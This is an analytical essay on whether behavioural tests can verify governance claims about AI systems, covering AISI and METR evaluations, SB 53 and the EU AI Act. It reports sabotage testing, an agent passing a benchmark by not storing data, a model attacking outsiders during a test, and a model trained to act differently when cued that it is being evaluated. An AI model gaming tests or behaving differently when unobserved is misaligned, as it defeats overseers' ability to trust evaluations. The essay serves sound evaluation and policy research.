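# Behavioural Testing, Reproducibility and the Verification of Governance Claims about AI Systems

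## Governance claims, behavioural tests and verification

A governance claim is a statement about an AI system made to satisfy or inform a law, a code of practice, an audit or a release decision. Examples include "This model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon" and "This model has no hidden objective". AI companies make most of these claims and base them largely on behavioural tests. In a behavioural test, evaluators give a system inputs and assess only its outputs and actions. Behavioural tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that elicit harmful behaviour.

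Some governance claims, however, concern latent properties, which examiners cannot observe directly and must infer from what they do observe. A model's objective is one example. A test can record that a model completed a task honestly, but examiners have to infer why it did so and whether it would do so again in circumstances they did not test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that gave four models chances to sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while a separate language model simulated the user and the software tools' outputs. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to replace the tested model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. An automated grader searched the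 transcripts for sabotage. The researchers read a subset of the transcripts it flagged, found that all of these were false alarms, and reported no sabotage by any of the four models. They added that their tests could miss a model that would sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping detection.

### From a test result to a claim

Transcripts become governance claims in stages: testers score them, the developer summarises the scores in a statement about the model, and a risk rating and a release decision follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its pre-release tests, shows the later stages. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than its existing model Claude Fable 5. It had already rated Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, and it found no new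 worrying properties of that kind in Opus 5. The assurance about Opus 5 therefore depends partly on the earlier rating of a different model. Ratings also change over time, so a claim needs a date and a named model version as well as evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

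The people who rely on such claims mostly see only the last stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists these people as users, policymakers, investors and insurers. A government agency that buys a coding tool has no laboratory to repeat the tests. Insurers have to price a risk they cannot measure, and some exclude AI-related harms altogether. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies also use results from outside testers to persuade governments that a model is safe to deploy. Yet public information rarely includes the precise test conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

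Governance claims therefore need verification, in which an independent party checks that the evidence supports the claim, not only that the paperwork is complete. Verification differs from evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues define as measuring, characterising or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, after an evaluator measures how often a model sabotages its work, a verifier checks whether those measurements justify the company's conclusions. Independence matters because a developer has a commercial interest in release, which can put its safety team under pressure to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early.

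A review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, shows what such a check involves. Anthropic argued in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives separate ratings for the information supplied, the rigour of the reasoning and METR's own agreement with each claim. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model, but its verdict was "uncertain" on the further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. Without that further claim, the lack of evidence is a much weaker reason to believe that the model has no such goals.

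A verifier can believe a claim and still find the argument for it weak. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk from AI systems automating research. METR still accepted the overall finding, though it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

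### Four kinds of claim

How far a test can support a claim depends on the form of the claim. Take a coding model, a system that writes and edits software. Its provider might assert any of the following:

1. *A capability is present.* The model can write a working exploit for a known security flaw.
2. *A failure rate is below a bound under stated conditions.* On tasks drawn at random from a named collection, fewer than 1 in 100 of the model's changes break the existing program.
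3. *A capability is below a ceiling.* The model cannot, without human help, break into a well-defended company network.
4. *A harmful tendency is absent.* The model has no tendency to insert hidden flaws when it expects no review.

One observation can prove that a model has a capability. If a model writes an exploit that runs, this proves it can write one, provided nobody gave it the answer.

The claim about the failure rate is decomposable, meaning that an examiner can split it into specified conditions, each with a measurable pass mark. A single run can neither confirm nor refute the claim, since a rate below 1 in 100 allows for an occasional failure. A large random sample supports or undermines it with a calculable degree of confidence. The result applies to tasks drawn in the same way from the same collection. If customers bring different tasks, the provider needs a new sample or an argument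 that the difference does not matter.

The remaining two are absence claims, which assert that the system lacks a harmful capability or property. They are hard to verify by testing because they cover every situation within their scope. If an examiner finds one situation in which the model does the harmful thing, that shows the model can do it and refutes the claim. A trial in which the model doesn't do it rules out the behaviour only in the situation tested, and perhaps in others that closely resemble it.

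Testing for a ceiling on a model's abilities is largely a matter of how much effort the testers make. A failed attempt may reflect clumsy instructions, missing tools or too little time, and a more determined attempt might succeed. METR raised this objection to Anthropic's case about Opus 4.6. The main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees, and the tests of its ability to conceal its reasoning did not use strong methods of drawing out that ability, such as additional training. More effort may not help when testing for a tendency, because a model that is able to insert a flaw may do so only in circumstances that the testers have not reproduced.

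A single episode can refute a claim about a model's tendencies. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the exercise during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. After that, no number of uneventful tests could restore the claim that this model never takes unsanctioned action against outsiders. Someone must still check that such an episode is genuine, since AISI's sabotage tests have produced false alarms. Claims about actions are also easier to refute than claims about objectives, because a harmful action can come from confusion or carelessness as well as from a harmful goal. METR, for example, treated the misbehaviour it knew of in Opus 4.6 as only weak evidence that the model had some misaligned goals.

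### Access levels

The access level, meaning how much of the system an outsider may see, also affects what the outsider can check. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted the usual vocabulary for these levels from software testing to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Describing the levels requires three terms. A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and gradients measure how a small change in one of these numbers would alter the result.

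| Access | What the examiner gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and read outputs | Test sets, hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities of possible outputs | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, training that brings out dormant capabilities |
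| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's internal results | Scrutiny of data and methods, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access in this scheme, and an examiner may have it alongside any of the others. In their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead put everything on one ladder, from behavioural access at the bottom, through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box access, to checks by a state using its legal authority at the top. A ladder makes it easy to compare the access a rule presumes with the access outsiders have. But it hides the fact that an examiner who has read the training documents and one who has inspected the activations know different things, and neither knows more in any straightforward sense.

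Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it, combine the two in three levels, and treat the length of the evaluation as a further dimension. Time can be a practical constraint. AISI and another outside evaluator, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues also say that black-box access can include the model's written reasoning, though evaluators do not always get it. In its sabotage tests, AISI had the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.

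Black-box access is enough for a behavioural test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The paper also makes the stronger claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for the inputs the auditor tried. It is harder to know whether it holds in situations where nothing suggests that an auditor is present, and many claims that a system does not behave in a certain way depend on this.

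### Satisfying a rule and checking a claim

Seth and Sankarapu distinguish legal sufficiency from verification feasibility. A filing is legally sufficient when it satisfies the rule, and verification is feasible when an outsider, with the access outsiders actually have, can check the claim in the filing. They illustrate the distinction with SB-53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. On their reading, the law accepts as evidence reports whose accuracy the developers themselves attest, together with incident disclosures. A developer can therefore comply in full while outsiders remain unable to check its claims about catastrophic risk.

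A provider can also break the rules while making verifiable claims, for example by missing a filing deadline when any competent laboratory could confirm every figure in its report. Compliance is therefore poor evidence that a claim has been verified, and a finding that outsiders cannot verify a claim does not mean that the provider broke the law or that the claim is false.

### A coding model with a clean record

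The coding model in the earlier example supposedly has no tendency to insert hidden flaws when it expects no review. "Expects" is shorthand here for the model's processing of cues that nobody will check its work. Suppose the provider offers a record of 10,000 coding tasks. The testers removed every sign of a reviewer that they could think of and found no planted flaws in the finished code.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a worst case in which Claude models deliberately insert bugs into code, undermining the company's efforts to make the next generation safe. Its evidence that current models are unlikely to do this includes audits it conducts before release.

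If a provider's record lists no flaws, this means only that the examiners recognised none with the tools they had. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, point out that a program that passes its tests has met the written requirements under assumed conditions, and that both the requirements and the assumptions are incomplete. In one of their cases, an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values and returns them on request. The agent's version ran six times faster because it did not store the values. Those in the benchmark were predictable, so the program could work out each one again when a test requested it, and none of the correctness tests failed. Krentsel and colleagues call this a false acceptance, meaning that the evaluator approves a program that would fail its users under some real condition.

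Better examiners would reduce that problem but not a second one. The claim is about work that the model expects nobody to review, but all the work on record was reviewed. To use the record as support for the claim, the provider has to assume that the model responded to the test as it would to a real absence of review, which the record alone does not establish.

Can such a record verify the provider's claim? If another laboratory runs the same 10,000 tasks and also finds nothing, does its result add support for the claim, or does it only confirm that the first laboratory reported its results correctly?

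## What laws and codes ask for, and what outsiders can check

In the coding example, the provider volunteered the claim that its model plants no hidden flaws when it expects no review. The difficulty of verifying that claim would matter much more if the law required providers to make it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that governance increasingly does require such claims. They say the frameworks that governments enacted between 2019 and early 2026 require reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, that it resists the first steps towards a loss of human control, and that its catastrophic capabilities are bounded. They conclude that the rules ask for more than outsiders can verify with the access they have. Their case about access is reasonable, but their account of what the rules require fits the legal texts much less well.

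### The audit gap and fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu place each law, code or guideline (an "instrument") at two points on their access ladder, where documents are one rung above behavioural access. A is the level of access implied by the evidence the instrument accepts, and V is the level independent verifiers can currently get. The audit gap is the interval from V up to A. If the accepted evidence implies grey-box access but outsiders can only query the model, the gap runs from behavioural to grey-box access.

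One rule fixes V for the whole exercise. It is the highest level of access that four outside evaluators (AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely had under voluntary agreements with developers in 2024 and 2025, leaving out special one-off arrangements. A colour then records how serious the gap is:

- *Green:* V is at least as high as A, so outsiders can verify the claim now.
- *Amber:* V is lower than A, but structured access could close the gap. Structured access means contracts and secure computing environments that let outsiders examine more than a model's outputs without the developer releasing the model.
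- *Red:* V is lower than A, and verifiers have no tools in use at scale that could close the gap.

Fragile assurance, their other term, applies to a single claim and the evidence for it. A claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support inferring the claim from it. A fragile claim may still be true. The coding provider's record shows why the definition needs both conditions. Other laboratories may well reproduce the record, but the claim stays fragile because all the work on record was reviewed.

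Seth and Sankarapu apply the colours to an inventory of 21 rows, none of which is entirely green. They count seventeen rows as new instruments since 2019, and their list spans thirteen jurisdictions. The other four are included for comparison: the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, a UN General Assembly resolution, the companies' own safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

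They explain their reasoning for two rows. For each, they ask what the instrument explicitly requires, what would have to be true of AI models for that requirement to make sense, what evidence the instrument accepts, and what access that evidence requires.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report on catastrophic risk and the reporting of critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu infer that developers must be able to characterise properties such as a model giving no real help with weapons of mass destruction and showing no precursors of loss of control. The accepted evidence is the developer's own reports and disclosures, so they classify the access as behavioural tests plus documents. They mark this row of their table red, arguing that behavioural tests and documents cannot verify that a model has no hidden objectives or that its potential for loss of control is bounded.

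Singapore's AI Verify is a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire. Companies that deploy AI systems run the tests and answer the questions, and third parties can review and reproduce the results with behavioural access alone. The properties it measures, such as demographic bias and robustness to specified inputs, are decomposable. Seth and Sankarapu colour this row half green and treat it as the best model in the inventory, since its claims are limited to what behavioural evidence can support. The other half is amber because the toolkit does not directly measure hidden objectives, a propensity to deceive or the stability of goals over long periods. That is a strange mark against it, because if nobody using AI Verify claims that a model lacks hidden objectives, outsiders have no such claim to check.

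Seth and Sankarapu use an "incentive gradient" to explain why the gap persists. Companies want to deploy quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and researchers prefer measurements they can make. Each pressure favours behavioural tests over slower work on a model's internals, and once such tests count as evidence under one rule, they are likely to count under later ones. Seth and Sankarapu present this as a reason to expect the gap to last, not as a proven cause.

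### What the texts require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or biometric identification. Under paragraph 4(c), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and depends partly on the interpretation tools available.

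Seth and Sankarapu object that the Act sets no standard of accuracy for the interpretation and no method for checking it. A provider could formally comply with a saliency map, which shows the parts of the input that most influenced the result. These maps are poor evidence about what the model is computing because of superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Their complaint about loose drafting is fair, but the Article is about a person reading an output, and the demand for knowledge of the model's internal workings is their own. A recruiter, for example, needs to know what a score of 70 means and when to distrust it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise treats correct interpretation as a skill oversight staff should have, alongside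 knowing a system's limits and their own tendency to trust it too much.

The duty also does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of paragraph 4(c), but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, is more relevant to hidden objectives. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that arises from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks" (Future of Life Institute, *Article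 55*). They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and track and report incidents (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

All of these duties require an activity rather than a result. Mitigation comes closest to requiring a result, since a provider can hardly mitigate a risk without judging how much of it remains. But the Article sets no acceptable level of remaining risk, and it does not require anyone to show that a model has no hidden objective.

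Providers can meet these duties by following the voluntary Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting describe it as one way to comply with a subset of the Act's obligations, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, according to *Article 55*, an online guide to the provision. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

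Seth and Sankarapu record the evidence the Code accepts simply as behavioural, but the Code very probably also treats three aspects of that evidence's quality separately. A framework text published by METR (2025) and keyed to the Code's measures commits a developer to scientific standards for "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". This is indirect evidence of the Code's wording, but the discussion around its drafting supports the inference. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to the chairs of the Code's working groups, defined each term separately, and RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected good practices for all three.

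Paskov and colleagues call a result internally valid to the extent that it is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. They call it externally valid to the extent that it represents the model's behaviour in other settings, and reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. They cite Meta's safety tests of its model Llama 3 as an example of weak external validity. The tests measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards through further training.

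Rerunning the provider's tasks could establish that the coding model's results are reproducible, but their external validity would still depend on whether its behaviour on reviewed work predicts its behaviour on unreviewed work. If the Code separates reproducibility from external validity, a provider that follows it must argue for external validity, where Seth and Sankarapu find behavioural evidence weakest. Paskov and colleagues suggest that evaluators document how their test conditions differ from real ones. That would expose many ordinary weaknesses, but a regulator could not learn from it whether the model behaves differently when its work is not reviewed.

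METR's text also calls for state-of-the-art methods of drawing out a model's abilities, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and safety margins. A safety margin makes sense only if there is a level that a capability should stay below. Developers who work this way will therefore end up making an absence claim, that the capability is below that level, even if nobody requires them to rule out a hidden objective.

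### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

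A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of third parties to assess risk, and its handling of the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models.

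None of this requires developers to show that catastrophic risk is absent. If an assessment found that a model might evade its developer's control, the developer could publish that finding, release the model and still satisfy the publication duties, provided its own framework allowed the release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, that the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, but "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

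The statute comes closest to addressing hidden objectives in its list of critical safety incidents. The list includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it is excluded. The developer must report such deception if it discovers it. Seth and Sankarapu treat this duty, together with the definition of catastrophic risk, as a requirement to establish that deception and its causes are absent.

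SB 53 provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek, so Seth and Sankarapu are wrong to say that it has no civil-penalty apparatus. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaches its own framework. Seth and Sankarapu are right that the legislature stepped back from stronger enforcement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments made to meet opponents' concerns cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

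The mistake about penalties matters because the ban on misleading statements is one of the few provisions aimed at the truth of what a developer says about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances does not break the rule, so an Attorney General would have to show more than that the developer was mistaken. Outsiders will also have trouble finding mistakes, because developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, and the summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will produce annual summaries of reported incidents, anonymised and aggregated, starting in January 2027.

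### Do the colours follow from the rule?

The inventory depends on how the instruments are coloured as well as on how the texts are read. By Seth and Sankarapu's rule, an instrument that accepts behavioural evidence should be green, because independent verifiers already have behavioural access. The colours don't match that rule when all 21 rows are sorted by the access they list.

| Access that the accepted evidence assumes | Instruments | Colour |
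|---|---|---|
| Behavioural only | EU Code of Practice; two US government (NIST) risk frameworks; Australian, Japanese and Saudi guidance; Council of Europe convention; OECD Recommendation | Amber |
| Behavioural only | Singapore's framework and AI Verify | Green and amber |
| Behavioural plus documents | EU AI Act, Article 55; Canadian voluntary code; South Korean act; Indian guidelines | Amber |
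| Behavioural plus documents | California's SB 53 | Red |
| Documents, partly grey-box | EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 | Red |
| White-box plus documents | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Red |
| Behavioural plus state verification | Chinese interim measures | Amber |
| Behavioural plus voluntary grey-box | UK approach and AISI's evaluations | Amber |
| Behavioural plus companies' internal evidence | Voluntary company frameworks | Amber |
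| None listed | UAE strategy | Amber |
| None listed | UN General Assembly resolution | No colour |

Nine rows assume only behavioural access, but none of them is simply green. SB 53 is red, while Article 55 and the Canadian, South Korean and Indian instruments are amber, although all of them list the same access. One rule sets V for every row, so rows with the same A should have the same colour.

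SB 53 might reasonably be rated amber, because the evidence it accepts includes documents, and structured access could let an outsider read the ones that developers redact or send only to the state. The stated rule gives no way to reach a red rating. In a diagram of the audit gap, Seth and Sankarapu show SB 53 as requiring grey-box and mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about a model's internal computations, but the row they work through for the same law lists only behavioural tests and documents.

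The most likely explanation is that A has two meanings. In the definition, it is the access that the accepted evidence assumes, but in the colouring of SB 53, it is the access an outsider would need to verify the claim (N). If the claim is that a model has no hidden objective, N may well be grey-box or higher, which would exceed both A and V. Comparing N with V is sensible, and arguably more useful than the comparison in the definition, but N depends entirely on which claim one attributes to the law. If the claim is that "the developer assessed catastrophic risk and published a summary of the results", N falls to the level of documents.

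Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the matrix is partly normative and that reviewers may disagree about borderline rows. They checked the rows for Article 55, SB 53, AI Verify and the Chinese measures against primary legal text, and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the other seventeen. Those seventeen include Article 14, which supplies their opening example and one of the red rows. The mistake about civil penalties is in the worked row for SB 53, which they did check, so checking against primary text did not guarantee accuracy.

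In their sensitivity analysis, Seth and Sankarapu recolour the five amber rows they consider most contestable, those for South Korea, India, the Council of Europe, the EU Code and the UK. They turn these rows green for decomposable claims, or red for claims about hidden objectives, and conclude that either way no instrument is free of a gap across all its claims. They do not test the assumption that these instruments make claims about hidden objectives at all, nor the red rows, which they regard as beyond dispute because verifiers lack the required access. They also count four red rows where the inventory has three, apparently because they include SB 1047 twice.

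V deserves a second look too, because it is based on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. These show what access private evaluators and AISI could usually get, but they leave out legal powers. Paskov and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act also lets the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose AI, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand further information, require mitigations and have a model removed from the market. If it uses those powers, verifiers in the EU may get access that no voluntary agreement has given them, but they would still need a way to recognise a hidden objective.

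### Accountable process instead of proof

The gap may be intentional. Many rules require an accountable process, with documented risk management, traceable tests and incident reports. Regulators in other fields rely on such duties because they cannot obtain absolute proof that a product is safe. An inspector can establish whether a company ran its tests, recorded the results and acted on them. On this view, criticising SB 53 for not requiring proof that a model has no hidden objectives holds the law to a standard that its drafters never adopted.

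Seth and Sankarapu raise this objection themselves. They concede that process duties suffice for decomposable claims and do not want to dismantle those duties. But they argue that, for the gravest risks, the wording of the rules goes beyond what process accountability can deliver.

That reply depends on the wording of the rules, which mostly supports the objection. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate, assess, mitigate and report. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach and summarise what they found. The premise that governance requires proof of absence is therefore too strong as a general account of these laws.

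Developers can bring absence claims, which say that a model lacks some ability, into the law through their own documents. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it wrote, and a breach can lead to a penalty. If a developer promises in its framework to release only models that cannot evade its control, its compliance depends on an absence claim that the legislature never wrote. A competitor that promises only to run a named set of tests before release takes on a duty that an inspector can check. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise procedures rather than results, which makes their promises easier to verify but less informative about the model.

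Companies also publish risk statements that no law requires, and these too can lead outsiders to rely on absence claims. Anthropic's rating of very low sabotage risk for Opus 4.6, for instance, rested partly on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals. An investor or agency that relies on the rating is also relying on that claim.

Laboratories can comply with a process rule without achieving its purpose, as a case from forensic science shows. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five laboratories' audits of software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA samples. It judged that all five audit reports could count as compliant with ASB 018, the 2020 standard for such audits, but all five fell short of the standard's purpose. The standard envisages that a laboratory will find the conditions under which the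 software fails and restrict its use accordingly, but the reports avoided presenting errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify the results. Vague verbs in the standard, such as "address" and "consider", let laboratories comply with little or no testing.

Five public reports are a small sample, and the conclusions rest on the researchers' interpretation of them. Still, one American court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence. In other cases, the laboratory had stated the range of DNA samples for which it had shown that the software worked, and federal courts used that definite limit to exclude results from samples outside it.

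Clearer minimum requirements could have fixed much of the trouble with ASB 018, because a laboratory can directly test how well software handles a given kind of DNA sample. SB 53, under which a developer "describes how" it "approaches" each matter, is open to the same kind of thin compliance, and better drafting would help there too. But better drafting would not help anyone establish a latent property, such as a model's having no hidden objective. To address that problem, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that adds evidence from inside the model, and they accept that if the pilot fails, rules should require narrower claims.

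They also list findings that would change their minds. One is that, within two to three years, oversight bodies routinely accept process evidence as enough to substantiate absence claims under the red instruments. This fits poorly with their own distinction between legal sufficiency and verification. An official's acceptance of a filing would show that it was legally sufficient, but would show something about the model only if the official had good grounds for accepting it.

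### The expectation gap in financial auditing

Accountants have argued about a similar problem, the audit expectation gap, since at least the 1970s. It is the distance between what auditors can verify and what users of financial statements expect them to have verified. For example, a shareholder may think a clean audit report rules out fraud, when the auditor has given a more limited opinion on the accounts. Seth and Sankarapu borrow the idea, but their audit gap is the distance between what a statute presumes and the access verifiers can obtain, regardless of anyone's expectations.

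The older idea seems to fit SB 53 better. The statute rests on few assumptions, but readers of a transparency report may assume a lot, especially if they read in a summary that tests found no evidence of dangerous goals and know that a law required the report. Even if the developer complied in full and every sentence in the summary is accurate, readers could come away believing that somebody verified that the system has no such goals.

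The two gaps call for different remedies. Wider access helps where a rule requires evidence that outsiders cannot examine. An expectation gap narrows when the report states what was tested, under what conditions, and which conclusions the tests cannot support. Two of Seth and Sankarapu's recommendations address the expectation gap. They want legal texts to state what behavioural tests and documents can establish, and separate standards for decomposable claims and for claims about latent absence. Both recommendations hold up even if Seth and Sankarapu have misread the statutes.

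AI verification also lags behind financial auditing in access to information. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share confidential information with financial auditors under controlled terms. AI developers that grant comparable access usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A financial auditor can ask for the ledger and the bank statements and compare them. It is much less clear which record an examiner should ask for to check the claim that a model has no hidden objective, and a longer run of clean behavioural tests may not be the right evidence.

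## Why a clean test record cannot establish absence

A clean test record can fail to establish absence in two ways. A system with a hidden tendency may behave under test exactly as a safe system would, so that no amount of the same testing can distinguish them. Alternatively, the two systems may behave differently under test, but so rarely that the testers stop before the difference appears. Longer testing solves only the second problem, and the amount needed can be calculated. People often confuse the two problems, perhaps because both fit the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's famous remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

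### When a safe and an unsafe system leave the same record

Seth and Sankarapu base their case on the point that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this as a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*.

In his framework, a hypothesis is a complete account of how a system would act in every possible interaction. An evaluation regime is a finite protocol, such as a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise, in which testers observe some of those interactions. The system may receive a signal that correlates with testing, such as a stock phrase in its instructions or the absence of real customer data. Evaluation awareness means only that the system's behaviour depends on such a signal, not that it is aware in the ordinary sense. The term covers both a system that merely breaks when a familiar format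 disappears and one that pursues a different objective outside tests.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Testers observe behaviour on a finite set of interactions and leave others unobserved.
2. The systems under consideration include some whose behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two different systems behave identically in every interaction that testers observe, and differently in some that they do not.

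So no behavioural test within that regime can tell the two systems apart. The probability of a transcript depends on how likely each signal is under testing, how likely the testers are to send each input, and how likely the system is to give each response. The testing set-up fixes the first two probabilities, so they are the same for both systems. By the third assumption, the response probabilities are the same too. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both systems, as does every score computed from the transcripts, so any rule for sorting the safe system from the unsafe one would do no better than chance.

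The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. The proof doesn't use the second assumption, which serves to make the third plausible, because a system that can respond to cues of testing can easily match a safe system where those cues appear and depart from it elsewhere. The dispute is therefore about whether a given model could have an unsafe twin of this kind, and how likely training is to produce it.

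Santos-Grueiro also sets a demanding standard for verification, counting a hypothesis as verifiable only if no other hypothesis would produce the same test results. A regulator can accept a weaker standard, because if every system consistent with the record were harmless, it would not matter which of them the provider had built. The record fails to establish absence only when at least one system consistent with it is harmful, and the theorem guarantees a difference outside the tests but not a harmful one.

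A harmful twin of the coding model from the earlier example would write sound code whenever its context contained a sign that the code would be reviewed, and plant a flaw otherwise. If the testers left one such sign in place, this twin would also produce the provider's 10,000 clean results. Adding more tasks would not help, since each would carry the same sign.

### Two demonstrations

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a toy simulation in which an agent must cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains fatal lava. Blue guardrail tiles always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but appear only half the time in the layouts that represent real use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. The other, a conditional agent, takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they are not. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the safe agent failed in 0.009% of test runs and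 the conditional agent in 0.008%, so the conditional agent had a very slightly better test record. In the layouts representing real use, the safe agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the conditional agent in 48.381%.

Santos-Grueiro wrote the agents' rules himself, so the simulation shows how the mechanism works but not whether language models have it. To test that, he trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to answer with one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On prompts that were not in its training data, the model gave the intended label 100% of the time in both settings. An examiner who always announced the evaluation would have recorded perfect results and found no evidence of the second policy.

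He then reworded the announcements while keeping their meaning, with 1,440 cases for each setting. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of the 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from the original 100%, calls the result a "policy risk gap" of about 0.84, and interprets it as the share of cases in which the model selected a different policy. His counts suggest instead that rewording mostly broke the answer format. The model gave no valid label in two-thirds of the cases, and 959 of the 960 valid labels were the cautious one, whichever setting the wording was supposed to convey.

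The one remaining label is more worrying for an examiner than the 0.84. A tester who suspected a second policy and tried to bring it out with a close paraphrase of the deployment wording would have seen it once in 1,440 attempts, even though it appeared every time under the right wording.

The experiment shows that a present-day language model can have an unsafe twin in the theorem's sense, and that ordinary training methods can create one with few resources. It does not show how often such models arise unintentionally, because the training rewarded the same switch that the tests then found.

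### How much the context reveals

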